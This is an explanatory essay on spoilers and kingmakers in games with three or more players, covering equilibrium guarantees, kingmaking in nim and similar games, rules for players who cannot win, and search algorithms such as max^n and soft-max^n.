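# Spoiler and kingmaker agents in multi-agent AI systems

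## Why two-player guarantees fail with three players

Spoilers and kingmakers are players who decide how a game turns out for others without improving their own result. For example, a trailing player in a board game may pick which of two leaders to attack, or a minor candidate may draw votes away from one of two front-runners. AI agents can play these roles wherever three or more of them share a game, a market or a network.

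Much of what AI researchers know about strong play comes from games in which no spoiler or kingmaker can arise. Checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker each have two sides, and what one wins the other loses. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who introduced the six-player poker program Pluribus, pointed out that the superhuman programs for these games all came from attempts to approximate a Nash equilibrium, which in games of this kind is a strategy that is safe against any opponent. That safety is lost with a third player because the proof of it depends on there being only two.

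### Payoffs, equilibrium and the security level

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A strategy is a player's complete plan of action. In a mixed strategy, the player picks among its options at random with set probabilities. For every combination of strategies, the rules give each player a payoff, such as points, money or a win. Utility is a separate number that measures how much a player wants an outcome. Textbooks often treat payoff and utility as the same thing, which causes little trouble unless a player cares about something the payoff doesn't include.

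*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines an equilibrium as a list of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise its own payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. In symbols, if *s* is the list and *pᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff, then *pᵢ(s)* ≥ *pᵢ(s; rᵢ)* for every player *i* and every strategy *rᵢ*, where *pᵢ(s; rᵢ)* is the payoff after player *i* alone switches to *rᵢ*. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. The definition considers only changes by one player at a time, and only their effect on that player's own payoff.

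A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. A strategy that guarantees this payoff is called a maximin strategy because it makes the player's minimum payoff as large as possible.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who always throws rock may lose every round, so that strategy guarantees only −1. A player who throws each of the three with probability one third is equally likely to win, lose or tie against any opponent, so the expected payoff is 0. No strategy guarantees more, since the opponent can use the same even mixture. The security level is therefore 0, and the even mixture is the maximin strategy. Both players also use it in the game's Nash equilibrium.

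### The argument for two players

The two ideas lead to the same strategy in every two-player zero-sum game, not just in rock-paper-scissors. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives a short proof.

Suppose two players, Ann and Ben, are playing equilibrium strategies, and Ben's payoff is always the negative of Ann's. Ben is already making his best reply to Ann's strategy, which is also the reply that leaves her with the least, so Ann is receiving the lowest payoff her strategy can give. If another strategy had a higher minimum, it would give her more than this against any strategy of Ben's, including his current one. She would then gain by switching, and their strategies would not be an equilibrium. Ann's equilibrium strategy is therefore a maximin strategy, and her equilibrium payoff is her security level.

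John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, which implies that Ann's and Ben's security levels sum to zero. The game therefore has a single value, which Ann can guarantee herself and Ben can prevent her from exceeding.

The conclusion concerns only payoffs, so it holds whatever Ben wants. If he is spiteful and wants Ann to lose for its own sake, his best strategy is the same one he would choose out of self-interest. If he is indifferent among several replies and picks one on a whim, plays badly, or always throws paper, Ann still gets at least the value of the game. A player using an equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't need to know who the opponent is. The guarantee has limits even with two players, though. The even mixture in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average against an opponent who always throws rock, and if the rules favour one seat, players have to take turns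 in it to break even.

### What a third player changes

When a third player, Cal, joins the game and the payoffs still sum to zero, whatever Ann loses must go to someone else, but not necessarily to the player who caused the loss. The two-player proof then fails because the reply that earns Ben the most is not necessarily the one that costs Ann the most. Ben and Cal can both be making their best replies while Ann's payoff is well above the lowest that her strategy could bring. Her payoff stays there only as long as both keep playing those replies, and they may have no reason of their own to do so.

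MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, built a small game that isolates the problem. Ann either relaxes or defends. Ben and Cal each attack either Ann or each other. An attack on Ann takes an amount β from her if she relaxes and nothing if she defends. If Ben and Cal attack each other, the attacks cancel. If one of them attacks Ann while the other attacks him, he loses β to his attacker.

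Suppose that Ann relaxes while Ben and Cal attack each other. Everyone gets 0, and this combination of strategies is an equilibrium. Ann would gain nothing by defending. If Ben attacked Ann instead, he would take β from her, but Cal would then take β from him, leaving him with 0 again. The equilibrium condition requires only that Ben not gain by switching, so it holds even though his switch would move β from Ann to Cal. If Ben and Cal both attack Ann, each gains β and she loses 2β.

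Ann could have avoided this by defending, which earns 0 whatever the others do. Her security level is therefore 0, the same as her equilibrium payoff, but her equilibrium strategy does not guarantee it. MacQueen and Wright call the shortfall *vulnerability*, which is the equilibrium payoff minus the lowest payoff the same strategy can earn when the others change theirs. They are concerned with self-play, in which an AI agent trains against copies of itself. The agent may learn to relax because its copies never exploit it, and then face unfamiliar agents that do.

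In larger groups, one defector can do far more damage than it suffers. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a bargaining table at which everyone gets 2 as long as all stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who remain get 0. Staying is an equilibrium, even if players can leave together, because anyone who leaves still gets only 1. But if one of a hundred players leaves, that player loses 1 and the other ninety-nine lose 2 each. Equilibrium requires only that deviators not gain, so Halpern uses a separate condition, *immunity*, for the harm to everyone else. A list of strategies is immune to a given number of deviators if they cannot make anyone who keeps to the list worse off.

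### Why "zero-sum" does not help

Halpern's table leaves room for mutual gain, but strict competition would not restore the guarantee, because requiring a game to be zero-sum restricts it very little once there are three players. Any game can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player who has no choices and whose payoff offsets the total of everyone else's. The original players then face exactly the same problem as before. *Ranking Games* (Brandt, Fischer and colleagues, 2008), a study of games whose outcome is an order of finish, credits this argument to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

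Adding a dummy player to a two-player game can make it zero-sum without solving the original players' coordination problem. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, use the Battle of the Sexes, in which a wife and husband choose separately between the opera and a football match. If both go to the opera, she gets 3 and he gets 2. If both go to the football, she gets 2 and he gets 3. If they go to different places, both get 0. Both ways of meeting are equilibria. If a dummy third player pays out whatever the couple receive, its payoff is −5 when they meet and 0 when they don't, so the three payoffs always sum to zero. The wife can still follow the opera equilibrium while her husband follows the football one, leaving both with 0.

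The guarantees can also fail in games without a dummy. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-player majority game in which each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0; otherwise the two in the majority get ½ each and the odd one out gets −1. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, and all three picking 0 and all three picking 1 are both equilibria. But a player who settles on 0 will lose 1 if the other two have settled on 1. Randomising evenly gives the best guarantee, and it still loses ½ on average against two opponents who make the same pick. Each player's security level is therefore −½. In a two-player zero-sum game, the security levels add up to 0, the same as the payoffs. Here they add up to −1½, and how the players treat one another decides how the remaining 1½ is divided.

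### Equilibria that do not fit together

The couple and the majority players share a difficulty that never arises in two-player zero-sum games. Nash called a game *solvable* if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that if you replace one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from another, the result is still an equilibrium. Every two-player zero-sum game is solvable in this sense, so Ann and Ben can work out different equilibria separately and their strategies will still form an equilibrium when they play each other. With three players, interchangeability can fail badly.

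The Lemonade Stand Game, a contest for computer programs set by Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder (*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*, 2011), makes the failure easy to see. Without communicating, three sellers simultaneously choose among twelve spots around an island, numbered like a clock face. Customers go to the nearest stand. If all three stands are on different spots, each seller earns, in dollars, the distance to the next stand clockwise plus the distance to the next stand counterclockwise. If two sellers share a spot, they get $6 each and the third gets $12. If all three share a spot, they get $8 each, so the total is $24 in every case.

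Stands at 12, 4 and 8 form an equilibrium. Each has a gap of four spots on either side and earns 8, and no seller can do better by moving alone. Stands at 1, 5 and 9 also form an equilibrium, as do those at 2, 6 and 10, and at 3, 7 and 11. Suppose Ann sets up at 12 and Cal at 8, both aiming for 12, 4 and 8, while Ben aims for 1, 5 and 9 and sets up at 1. Ann earns 5, Ben 8 and Cal 11. Each seller correctly followed an equilibrium strategy, but their three strategies together do not form an equilibrium, since Ann could earn 7 by moving to the far side of the island. If each seller picked one of the twelve spots at random every day, the three would be evenly spaced once in 72 days on average.

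*Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) shows that the game has equilibria besides the even spacings. Brown and Sandholm, who use the game to make this same point, describe only the even spacings as equilibria. The extra equilibria make the problem worse. With Ben at 4 and Cal at 8, Ann earns 8 from any spot on the long arc from 9 round to 3, and any spot from 10 round to 2 leaves the three in equilibrium. If she moves from 12 to 2, she still earns 8, but Ben drops to 6 and Cal rises to 10. When two sellers sit directly opposite each other, the third earns 6 wherever it goes, and its position only determines how the other two divide the remaining 18.

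Repetition makes it easier to choose an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues ran two tournaments, in 2009 and 2010, each with programs from nine teams and games lasting 100 days. Random play would put some pair of sellers opposite each other in about 23 per cent of rounds. In the tournaments, this happened in 67.6 per cent of rounds in 2009 and 96.7 per cent in 2010. So programs by different designers can reach a shared equilibrium if they can watch one another for long enough. The seller left out of the pair gets 6, its security level, instead of an equal share of 8.

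Players may also be unable to find an equilibrium. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games* (2025) notes that computing one is PPAD-hard outside two-player zero-sum games, which means that nobody knows a fast general method and researchers widely conjecture that none exists.

### Where some safety survives

Some games with three or more players are safer. Brandt and colleagues mention a class of "unilaterally competitive" games, in which any change of strategy that leaves a player at least as well off leaves every other player no better off. In these games, equilibria are interchangeable and each player gets the same payoff in all of them. The definition also means that no player can help or hurt another without changing their own payoff. Suppose that Ben could switch between two strategies without affecting his own payoff. Neither switching nor switching back could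 help Ann, so her payoff must be the same under both. MacQueen and Wright prove a looser guarantee for games that nearly break down into separate two-player contests. If equilibrium play in the whole game is also close to equilibrium in each of those contests, vulnerability stays within a bound. Their game of attack and defence breaks down in this way but fails the further condition, because Ben and Cal would each do better in a separate contest with Ann by attacking her.

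A strategy can still do well without a guarantee. Ganzfried and colleagues entered an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker, a simplified game with a four-card deck, against ten programs from a class project, and it finished with the highest total. This is evidence that equilibrium play can do well against varied opponents, but it is much weaker evidence about opponents not designed to win, since the students presumably wrote their programs to win.

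### Five terms for players who upset the result

Several words, with different meanings, describe the kind of player Ben became when he turned on Ann. One day on the island can illustrate them all. On the last day of the season, Ann is too far behind to finish first, and Ben and Cal are tied. Ben's stand is at 4 and Cal's is at 8. Ann will earn 8 from any spot between 9 and 3. If she picks 3, Cal wins the season, and if she picks 9, Ben wins.

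Ann is a *kingmaker*, a player who cannot win but whose choice settles which other player does. *Player preferences in N-player games* (Edixhoven and Kosters, 2018) applies the word to a player who has no winning move but whose action determines the winner. Kingmaker describes a player's position in the game, while *spoiler* describes the conduct of a player who deprives another of a result they would otherwise have had, without gaining from it. Ann acts as a spoiler if she moves from her usual place at 12 to 3. She is *indifferent* if her utility is the same at 3 as at 9, though the choice matters a great deal to Ben and Cal. She is *spiteful* if she wants Ben to get less for its own sake. She has an *idiosyncratic utility* if she has a goal that the analyst's model leaves out, such as loyalty to Cal, a grudge from an earlier season, or an instruction from her employer always to set up at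 3. Ben sees only a stand at 3, so he can't tell which of these preferences led her to put it there.

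## Players who cannot win but choose who does

On the last day of the lemonade season, Ann could no longer finish first, but her choice of spot decided whether Ben or Cal did. This kind of choice can be described exactly in a simpler game, where players take turns, everyone sees the whole position, nothing depends on chance, and one player wins. A player can *force a win* if it has a strategy that wins whatever the others do. In a *kingmaking position*, every move available to the player whose turn it is (the kingmaker) lets some other player force a win, and the choice of move determines which player that is.

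### Gladiators and stones

Three gladiators have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Each in turn must attack one of the others. The weaker of the two dies, and the stronger loses as much strength as the weaker one had. The last gladiator alive wins.

Suppose the gladiator with strength 5 moves first. If he attacks 3, he wins but is left with a strength of 2, and then loses to 4. If he attacks 4, he is left with 1 and loses to 3. Now suppose 4 moves first. If he attacks 3, he is left with 1 and loses to 5. If he attacks 5, he dies and leaves 5 with a strength of 1, so 3 wins. If 3 moves first, he dies in either fight, and the gladiator he didn't attack beats the weakened survivor. The first to move can therefore choose the winner but cannot win himself, because whoever survives the first fight has a strength of at most 2, while the gladiator who stayed out has at least 3.

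The game of nim gives an even smaller example. Players take turns removing stones from piles. On each turn a player takes one or more stones from a single pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Ann, Ben and Cal play in that order, with one pile of 1 and one pile of 2. Ann has three possible moves:

- She takes the single stone. Ben takes the pile of 2 and wins.
- She takes the whole pile of 2. Ben takes the single stone and wins.
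- She takes one stone from the pile of 2, leaving two single stones. Ben has to take one of them, and Cal takes the other and wins.

Ann can't win even if the others blunder, because three stones last for three turns at most and her second turn would be the fourth. But Ben's and Cal's results depend entirely on her.

### Where backward induction stops

The standard way to solve games like these is backward induction. The analyst starts from the final positions, where the winner is known, and works backwards, assuming at each position that the player to move picks the best option. With two players this always produces an answer, because at each position either the player to move has a winning move or every move lets the other player win.

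*Stable Winning Coalitions* (Loeb, 1996) describes how the method can fail with three players. If one of Ann's moves leads to a win for her, she takes it. If all her moves lead to a win for Ben, Ben wins. But if some lead to a win for Ben and others to a win for Cal, the method can't determine who wins, because all her options give her the same payoff. It would need some further fact about Ann, such as whom she likes or whether she chooses at random.

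The gap also affects earlier positions. Suppose the game starts with two piles of 2. If Ann takes a whole pile, Ben takes the other and wins. If she takes one stone, Ben faces piles of 1 and 2, the position just described, and becomes the kingmaker, able to let either Cal or Ann win. Whether Ann's move wins therefore depends on a choice by Ben that doesn't affect his own result.

One response is to keep the uncertainty in the analysis. Edixhoven and Kosters give a position a list of possible winners, which can contain further lists when the choice passes to a later player. The lists record who can choose what but don't predict a winner.

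### Positions in which nobody can force a win

Propp (1998), in *Three-player impartial games*, instead assumed nothing about how losers behave. He asked only whether one player can force a win against the other two combined. In the impartial games he studied, every player has the same moves available, and the last player to move wins. Each position falls into one of four classes. The player about to move, the second in line, or the third in line, who has just moved, may have a forced win. Propp called the remaining positions, where no player can force a win, "queer".

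The analyst can sort positions into these classes from the end of the game backwards:

- The player to move can force a win if some move leads to a position that is a forced win for whoever has just moved.
- The second in line can force a win if the player to move has at least one move, and every move leads to a forced win for whoever is then about to move.
- The third in line can force a win if every move leads to a forced win for whoever is then second in line.
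- In all other positions nobody can force a win.

Under these rules, no player can force a win from piles of 1 and 2 stones. Adding a third pile of one stone lets Ann force a win. She takes one stone from the pile of 2, leaving three single stones. Ben, Cal and Ann then take one each, so Ann takes the last stone and wins.

Propp proved that when any impartial game is played alongside two nim piles of 2, no player can force a win. Loeb gives a short version of the proof.

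Suppose a pile of 2 sits alongside *G*, Ann is to move, and Cal, third in line, can force a win. If Ann takes both stones, only *G* is left with Ben to move, so *G* must be a win for the second in line. If Ann takes one stone and Ben takes the other, only *G* is left with Cal to move, so *G* must also be a win for the player to move. *G* can't be both, so the third in line never has a forced win when a pile of 2 is present.

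With the second pile of 2 added, Cal still has no forced win, for the same reason. Ann would need to move to a position that is a forced win for the player who has just moved, but she can't, because every move she makes leaves at least one pile of 2. Ben would need every move of Ann's to give him a forced win as the next to move. If *G* has any moves left, Ann can make one there and leave both piles of 2, and as just shown, a player about to move with both piles present can't force a win. If *G* has no moves left, only the two piles of 2 remain, and the earlier example showed that Ben can't force a win from there.

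Propp compares such positions to a black hole, because adding any game to one only gives another position of the same kind. He remarks that most positions are of this kind in the three-player version of almost any game with a good two-player theory. Loeb's classification of Nim games with two non-empty piles is consistent with this, since only the game with a single stone in each pile has a forced win.

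Loeb also estimated how common forced wins are in games generally. He imagined a game as a branching tree in which every position offers two moves and the game lasts *k* moves. At each position, chance decides which of the three players is to move, and at each ending, chance decides who wins. Let *a* be the probability that Ann can force a win in a tree one move shorter. If Ann moves first, which happens a third of the time, she needs a forced win in at least one of the two branches, with probability 2*a* − *a*². If someone else moves first, she needs one in both, with probability *a*². Her chance in the longer tree is therefore

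⅓(2*a* − *a*²) + ⅔*a*² = *a*(⅔ + ⅓*a*).

Since *a* is never more than ⅓, each extra move multiplies her chance by 7/9 or less. In a ten-move game, the chance that any of the three players can force a win is about 3 per cent, and it tends to zero as games get longer. Real games are not random trees, and Loeb warns against using the model for any particular game. But the model suggests that a player can force a win in a three-player game only if the rules have some special structure, whereas one player can always force a win in a two-player game of this kind.

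A no-forced-win position need not be a kingmaking position, and the player to move may still have good chances. But there is always a kingmaking position somewhere further on. If play keeps moving from one no-forced-win position to another, it eventually reaches one where every available move gives someone a forced win. No move gives it to the player to move, and the moves don't all give it to the same rival, because in either case the position would already have had a forced win. The player to move is therefore a kingmaker. Uncertainty about who will win a game of this kind always depends on how some player who has already lost will choose.

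### Why a player would rather let a rival choose

In a three-player position where nobody can force a win, any two players can together ensure that one of them wins. Classical cooperative game theory, which lets players make binding agreements and share the prize, therefore values the position at a third of the prize for each player. With piles of 1 and 2, Ann gets as much as her rivals even though she cannot win, because she can trade her choice of winner for a share of the prize.

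Loeb studied games in which players can't share the prize or enforce a deal. In these games, a player who will never be the winner gains little from joining a team that can guarantee a win for one of its members. Ann and Ben can guarantee that Ben wins, for example, but Ann gets nothing. Loeb calls a coalition *stable* if it can guarantee that one of its members wins, if the players outside it could end up choosing any of its members as the winner, and if no smaller group within it is stable. With piles of 1 and 2, the only stable coalition is Ben and Cal. One of them will win, and Ann decides which. With two piles of 2, it is Ann and Cal, and Ben decides. Loeb proved that every game of this type has at least one stable coalition.

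The kingmaker is therefore in the worst position, since she is certain to lose. A player who can either choose which of two rivals wins or let one rival choose between her and the other should let the rival choose. Ann does this when, faced with two piles of 2, she takes a single stone.

Loeb quantified the preference by assuming that players have no favourites, so a kingmaker picks each rival half the time. Ann's chance of winning is then 0 if she chooses the winner and ½ if a rival chooses between her and the other rival. It is also ½ if she can choose which rival picks the winner, as she can with piles of 1 and 4. If she chooses who will name the chooser, her chance is ¼, because that player may name her. As the chain gets longer, her chance approaches ⅓ from both sides but never reaches it. Positions that look symmetrical because nobody can force a win usually favour someone. In Loeb's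 random trees, all three pairs of players form stable coalitions in only 8 of 23 large games.

The definition of a stable coalition doesn't specify which member the outsiders will pick, but the numbers depend on an assumption about that choice. Other authors have made very different assumptions.

### Rules for players who cannot win

The simplest assumption is that a losing player picks a move at random. Loeb objects that the result then depends on irrelevant details of the rules. If chess players could move their rooks with either hand but everything else only with the left, a player choosing at random would move rooks more often. Nim has the same problem. With piles of 1 and 2, Ann favours Ben by two to one if she moves at random, simply because two of her three moves give him the game.

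In 1978, Shuo-Yen Robert Li proposed that losses should differ in value. The last player to move does best, the one who moved just before comes second, and everyone plays for the highest place still available. *Three-player NIM with podium rule* (Nowakowski, Santos and Silva, 2020) calls this the podium rule. A kingmaker under this rule always favours the next player in turn. For example, when Ann, Ben and Cal play in that order with piles of 1 and 2, Ann lets Ben win because she then makes the second-to-last move and comes second. If she let Cal win, she would come third.

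With losses ranked in this way, every position has a predicted winner. Li's test for nim is to write the pile sizes in binary and add up each column separately. If every total is a multiple of 3, the third in line wins. Three piles of 2 pass the test, so Cal wins if everyone plays by the podium rule. This is consistent with Propp's theorem that nobody can force a win there, because Cal wins only if Ann and Ben each care about second place and don't decide to stop him. Nowakowski and colleagues extended Li's test to determine which of the other two players wins when some total is not a multiple of 3.

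Ranking losses works less well when a player's choice doesn't affect its place. If the gladiators cared about surviving longer, 4 would attack 3 and come second instead of attacking 5 and dying first. But 5 comes second whichever opponent he attacks, and 3 dies first either way, so both remain indifferent. Organisers of Diplomacy tournaments face a similar problem when they decide what a losing position is worth. Brown (2025), in *Three-player combinatorial games*, a Leiden thesis that compares these approaches, notes that a ranking can also lead a player certain to lose to sabotage its own position to help the next player in turn. Propp objects, more basically, that Li's predictions require opponents who play perfectly, while a sensible person playing for money looks for opponents who don't.

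Under McCarthy's revenge rule, a player who can't win should hurt whoever has hurt it most, so its choice depends on what has happened in the game. Duncan's *Mitigating Non-Strategic Coalitions* traces the rule to about 1950, when John McCarthy, later a founder of AI research, was playing games with John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik. Philip Straffin built a theory of three-player games on the rule in 1985.

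Letting a rival choose the winner is less useful if that rival takes revenge. If Ann takes one stone from two piles of 2, Ben can't win but can choose who does. Ann would have a chance if Ben had no favourite, but he takes revenge on her for putting him in that position by letting Cal win. Loeb points out the same effect in positions where a player can choose which rival will pick the winner. That player wins half the time if the rivals have no favourites, but loses under Straffin's theory.

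The revenge rule also has gaps. At the start of a game nobody has hurt anyone, so Ann can't use it to decide which rival to favour. Duncan notes that later on, it may be unclear who is to blame, two opponents may be equally responsible, or a player may have only its own mistakes to blame. Propp adds that the rule works only if players can see all the way to the end of the game and recognise that they have lost. But if they can see that far, at least one of them knew before the first move that it couldn't win, and Propp wonders why that player would be playing.

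Game designers can also take the choice away. The Stop-Next rule, which dates from 2002, forbids a player from letting the next player win on the next turn if there is any alternative. With piles of 1 and 2 stones, Ann must leave two single stones, and Cal wins. With two piles of 2, Ann must take one stone, Ben must then leave two single stones, and Ann wins.

Duncan recommends the rule because players can see whether someone has obeyed it, but he also shows how a player can exploit it. In Chromatix, a connection game in which each player's pieces are partly shared with the others, Pink can arrange for both Pink and Maroon to be one move from winning. Grey must block Maroon, and the only blocking move completes Pink's connection. The rule also applies only to a win on the next turn, so a losing player may still set up the next player for a later win, or the third player for an immediate one.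 In games that rank the losers, blocking can also lower the blocker's rank. In Duncan's example from the game Alaric, obeying the rule drops White from second place with 3 points to a tie for last with none. His modified rule makes an exception for some such cases, but not all.

The same two nim positions, with Ann moving first, come out differently under each assumption:

| Assumption about a player who cannot win | Piles of 1 and 2 | Piles of 2 and 2 |
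|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody can force a win | Nobody can force a win |
| Picks any legal move at random | Ben ⅔, Cal ⅓ | Cal ⅔, Ann ⅓ |
| Podium rule | Ben | Ben |
| McCarthy's revenge rule | Ben or Cal, depending on earlier grievances | Ben or Cal |
| Stop-Next rule | Cal | Ann |

Another possibility is to change what counts as winning. *An Extension of the Normal Play Convention to N-player Combinatorial Games* (Spindler, 2019) uses a rule under which the player who can't move loses and everyone else wins. With piles of 1 and 2, Ann can now save herself by taking the pile of 2. Ben then has to take the last stone, which leaves Cal unable to move. But a player who is sure to win can still be indifferent about who loses. If Ann took the single stone instead, Ben would be safe whether he took one stone or two, and his choice would decide whether Ann or Cal lost. Duncan uses the name *princemaking*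 for a related problem in which a player certain to win decides who comes second. One of his remedies is to exclude that player from the rest of the game.

Indifference can matter with only two players if one player's gain isn't the other's loss. *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games* (Bhagat, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) studies two players who take turns removing pebbles from a heap and keep what they remove. Each wants as many pebbles as possible. Before the game, each commits to breaking ties either in the opponent's favour ("friendly") or against the opponent ("antagonistic").

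For example, suppose the heap has 14 pebbles and a player must take 3 or 5 at a time. If both players are friendly, they take 3, 3, 5 and 3, so the first player gets 8 and the second gets 6. If both are antagonistic, they take 5, 5 and 3, leaving one pebble that nobody can take. The first player still gets 8, but the second gets only 5. When the rules allow just two sizes of move, Bhagat and colleagues prove that each player does at least as well when both are friendly as when both are antagonistic, and that a friendly player never gains by unilaterally switching to antagonism. The second result can fail with three sizes, such as 4, 5 and 9.

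A declared commitment makes the prediction exact, but the model assumes the commitment without explaining why a player would make or keep it. The model also doesn't carry over easily to kingmaking. With two players, being friendly has only one meaning, but a kingmaker who is friendly to Ben is antagonistic to Cal.

### Programs that have to guess

A game-playing program has to choose a move, so it must fill this gap. The usual method for games with three or more players is max^n, which Luckhardt and Irani introduced in 1986. It gives each final position a list of scores, one for each player. At each earlier position, it assumes that the player to move picks the option with the highest score for itself, and it copies that option's list to the earlier position.

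Sturtevant and Bowling (2006), in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents*, give an example of what happens in a tie. Player 1 chooses among three moves, then player 2 chooses between two outcomes. The numbers are the scores of players 1, 2 and 3.

| Player 1's move | Player 2's left option | Player 2's right option |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 3, 5) | (6, 1, 3) |
| b | (6, 4, 0) | (3, 5, 2) |
| c | (6, 4, 0) | (1, 4, 5) |

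After move *a*, player 2 goes left to get 3 instead of 1. After *b*, player 2 goes right to get 5 instead of 4. After *c*, player 2 gets 4 either way. Programs traditionally break such ties to the left because this lets them skip more of the tree. Max^n therefore predicts (6, 4, 0) after *c*, and player 1 chooses *c* expecting to get 6 and finish ahead.

If the program broke ties to the right, it would predict a payoff of only 1 for player 1 after *c*. Player 1 would then choose *b*, and player 2 would finish ahead with 5. If player 1 chooses *c* but player 2 actually goes right, player 3 finishes ahead. The tie-breaking rule was adopted for speed, but it amounts to an assumption about player 2's preferences. Any of the three players can finish ahead, depending on which choice the program predicts for player 2 and which one player 2 actually makes.

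A program could avoid the guess by assuming that all its opponents will combine to keep its score down, which gives it its security level. Sturtevant and Bowling consider this assumption too pessimistic, since it requires opponents to sacrifice their own scores and coordinate perfectly. Their alternative, soft-max^n, keeps more than one prediction. At each position, it discards an option only if every possible outcome of that option is worse for the player to move than every possible outcome of some other option. It then passes the possible outcomes of all the remaining options up the tree. After move *c*, player 1 now sees that the score could be 6 or 1.

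A program that sees the risk still needs a rule for choosing a move. Sturtevant and Bowling chose the move with the highest average score. This rule is simple, but it treats all the remaining outcomes as equally likely. In the example, *c* averages 3.5 for player 1 and *b* gives a certain 3, so the program would still choose *c*. A more cautious rule would choose *b*. The method helps most when a player can avoid the risk without giving up any possible points. *Robust Algorithms For Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant, 2006) gives a case in which one move earns player 1 a certain 30 points, while another earns 30 or −30 depending on how player 2 breaks a tie. Max^n can rate the two moves as equal, but soft-max^n chooses the safe one.

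Sturtevant and Bowling tested the method on three-player Spades, a card game in which players bid on how many rounds, or tricks, they will win. Making the bid scores ten points per trick bid, and missing it loses the same amount. Each extra trick earns a point, but a player loses 100 points for every ten extra tricks. The programs could see all the cards. Some tried to avoid extra tricks, which is generally the better strategy, while others took as many tricks as they could. Each program had a model of its opponents' goals. Each pairing played 600 games, with the seats rotated so that two equally good types would each win half.

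The table shows how often the trick-avoiding type won against the trick-taking type:

| Trick-avoider's model of its opponents | Trick-takers model it correctly | Trick-takers assume it is like them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Wrong: assumes they avoid tricks too | 53.5% | 44.0% |
| Generic, with soft-max^n | 68.5% | 53.5% |

When both types assumed that everyone was like themselves, as programs for two-player games normally do, the better strategy lost more often than it won. The generic model, which assumed only that opponents would rather make their bids than miss them, recovered much of the loss but still fell short of a correct model. Players using it were also less successful against other trick-avoiders, winning 46 per cent of games against those that had modelled them correctly. Sturtevant, Zinkevich and Bowling (2006) later replaced the sets of outcomes with probabilities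 in *ProbMaxn*, which did better than both earlier methods at Spades against unknown opponents.

The main Spades experiment is good evidence that a program does badly when it mistakes its opponents' goals, but only indirect evidence about kingmakers, since both types were still trying to score points for themselves. Sturtevant and Bowling came closer to testing kingmakers in a separate test by adding a type that tried first to make its own bid and then to make as many opponents as possible miss theirs. A program tracked the other players' moves and ruled out any type that would not have made them. Over 900 hands, it ruled out the trick-takers 103 times and the trick-avoiders 106 times, but the new type only 51 times, because that type often played like one of the others. Sturtevant and Bowling also warn that human players may not fit any listed type, in which case the program could rule out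 every candidate within a few hands and have no model left.

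## Indifferent players inside an equilibrium

The game-playing programs had trouble because the rules didn't specify how an indifferent opponent would break a tie. A Nash equilibrium may not resolve this, even though it gives every player a strategy, including the players who are going to lose. The result may still depend on a player who would do just as well with another strategy and so has no reason to keep to the prescribed one.

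### The hand-raising game

Brandt and colleagues study this problem in *ranking games*, where each outcome ranks the players. Every player likes a higher place at least as much as a lower one, prefers first place to last, and doesn't care how the others are placed. In a single-winner game, first place has a utility of 1 and every other place has a utility of 0.

In their example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each decide simultaneously whether to raise a hand. Alice wins if the number of raised hands is odd, Bob wins if it is two, and Charlie wins if it is zero.

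The game has only one *pure* equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. Bob raises his hand, Alice and Charlie keep theirs down, and Alice wins. If Bob lowered his hand, Charlie would win. If Charlie raised his, Bob would win. Bob and Charlie are both kingmakers, because each loses whether or not he switches, but by switching he can take the win from Alice and give it to the other. The equilibrium holds only if neither uses that power.

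Alice might reason that Charlie will keep his hand down because he can never win with it up. She can't predict Bob's choice this way. He wins with his hand up if exactly one of the others raises a hand, and with his hand down if both do. His best choice depends on what he expects the others to do, which he can't infer from the rules.

Alice can avoid relying on either of them by tossing a coin to decide whether to raise her hand. Raising it always changes whether the total is odd or even, so she wins half the time whatever the others do. She can't guarantee more, because Bob could toss a coin too. Her security level is therefore ½, while Bob's and Charlie's are 0. To win for certain, she needs both of them to cooperate, though they get nothing from it.

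### Quasi-strict equilibrium

In 1973 the game theorist John Harsanyi proposed a stricter condition that rules out equilibria like Alice's. In a *quasi-strict* equilibrium, each player plays every one of its best replies with positive probability, so any option it never plays would earn it less.

Brandt and colleagues point out that a pure equilibrium of a ranking game can never meet this condition. Whoever comes last gets 0, the lowest possible payoff. That player's other options can't give less than 0, and in an equilibrium they can't give more, so all of the player's options are best replies. But the player uses only one of them. In a single-winner game, the same is true of everyone except the winner.

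The hand-raising game has a quasi-strict equilibrium in which Bob always raises his hand, while Alice and Charlie each toss a coin. Alice and Bob each win half the time, and Charlie never wins. Alice could have guaranteed herself the same chance. If Bob lowered his hand, his chance would fall to a quarter. Charlie has nothing to gain or lose, but he can't affect anyone's chances on his own as long as Alice keeps tossing her coin.

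Quasi-strictness has two limitations. First, some three-player games have no quasi-strict equilibrium, although every two-player game has one. Second, players who randomise are still indifferent among the options they mix. This is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game, but with three players, switching between those options can move payoff from one rival to the other.

### The price of cautiousness

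Brandt and colleagues measure what a player might give up by playing safe. Their *price of cautiousness* is a player's lowest equilibrium payoff divided by its security level. This ratio is always 1 in two-player ranking games. It is also 1 for Alice in the hand-raising game, because her lowest equilibrium payoff is ½, the same as her security level. It would be 2 if it were calculated from the pure equilibrium in which she always wins.

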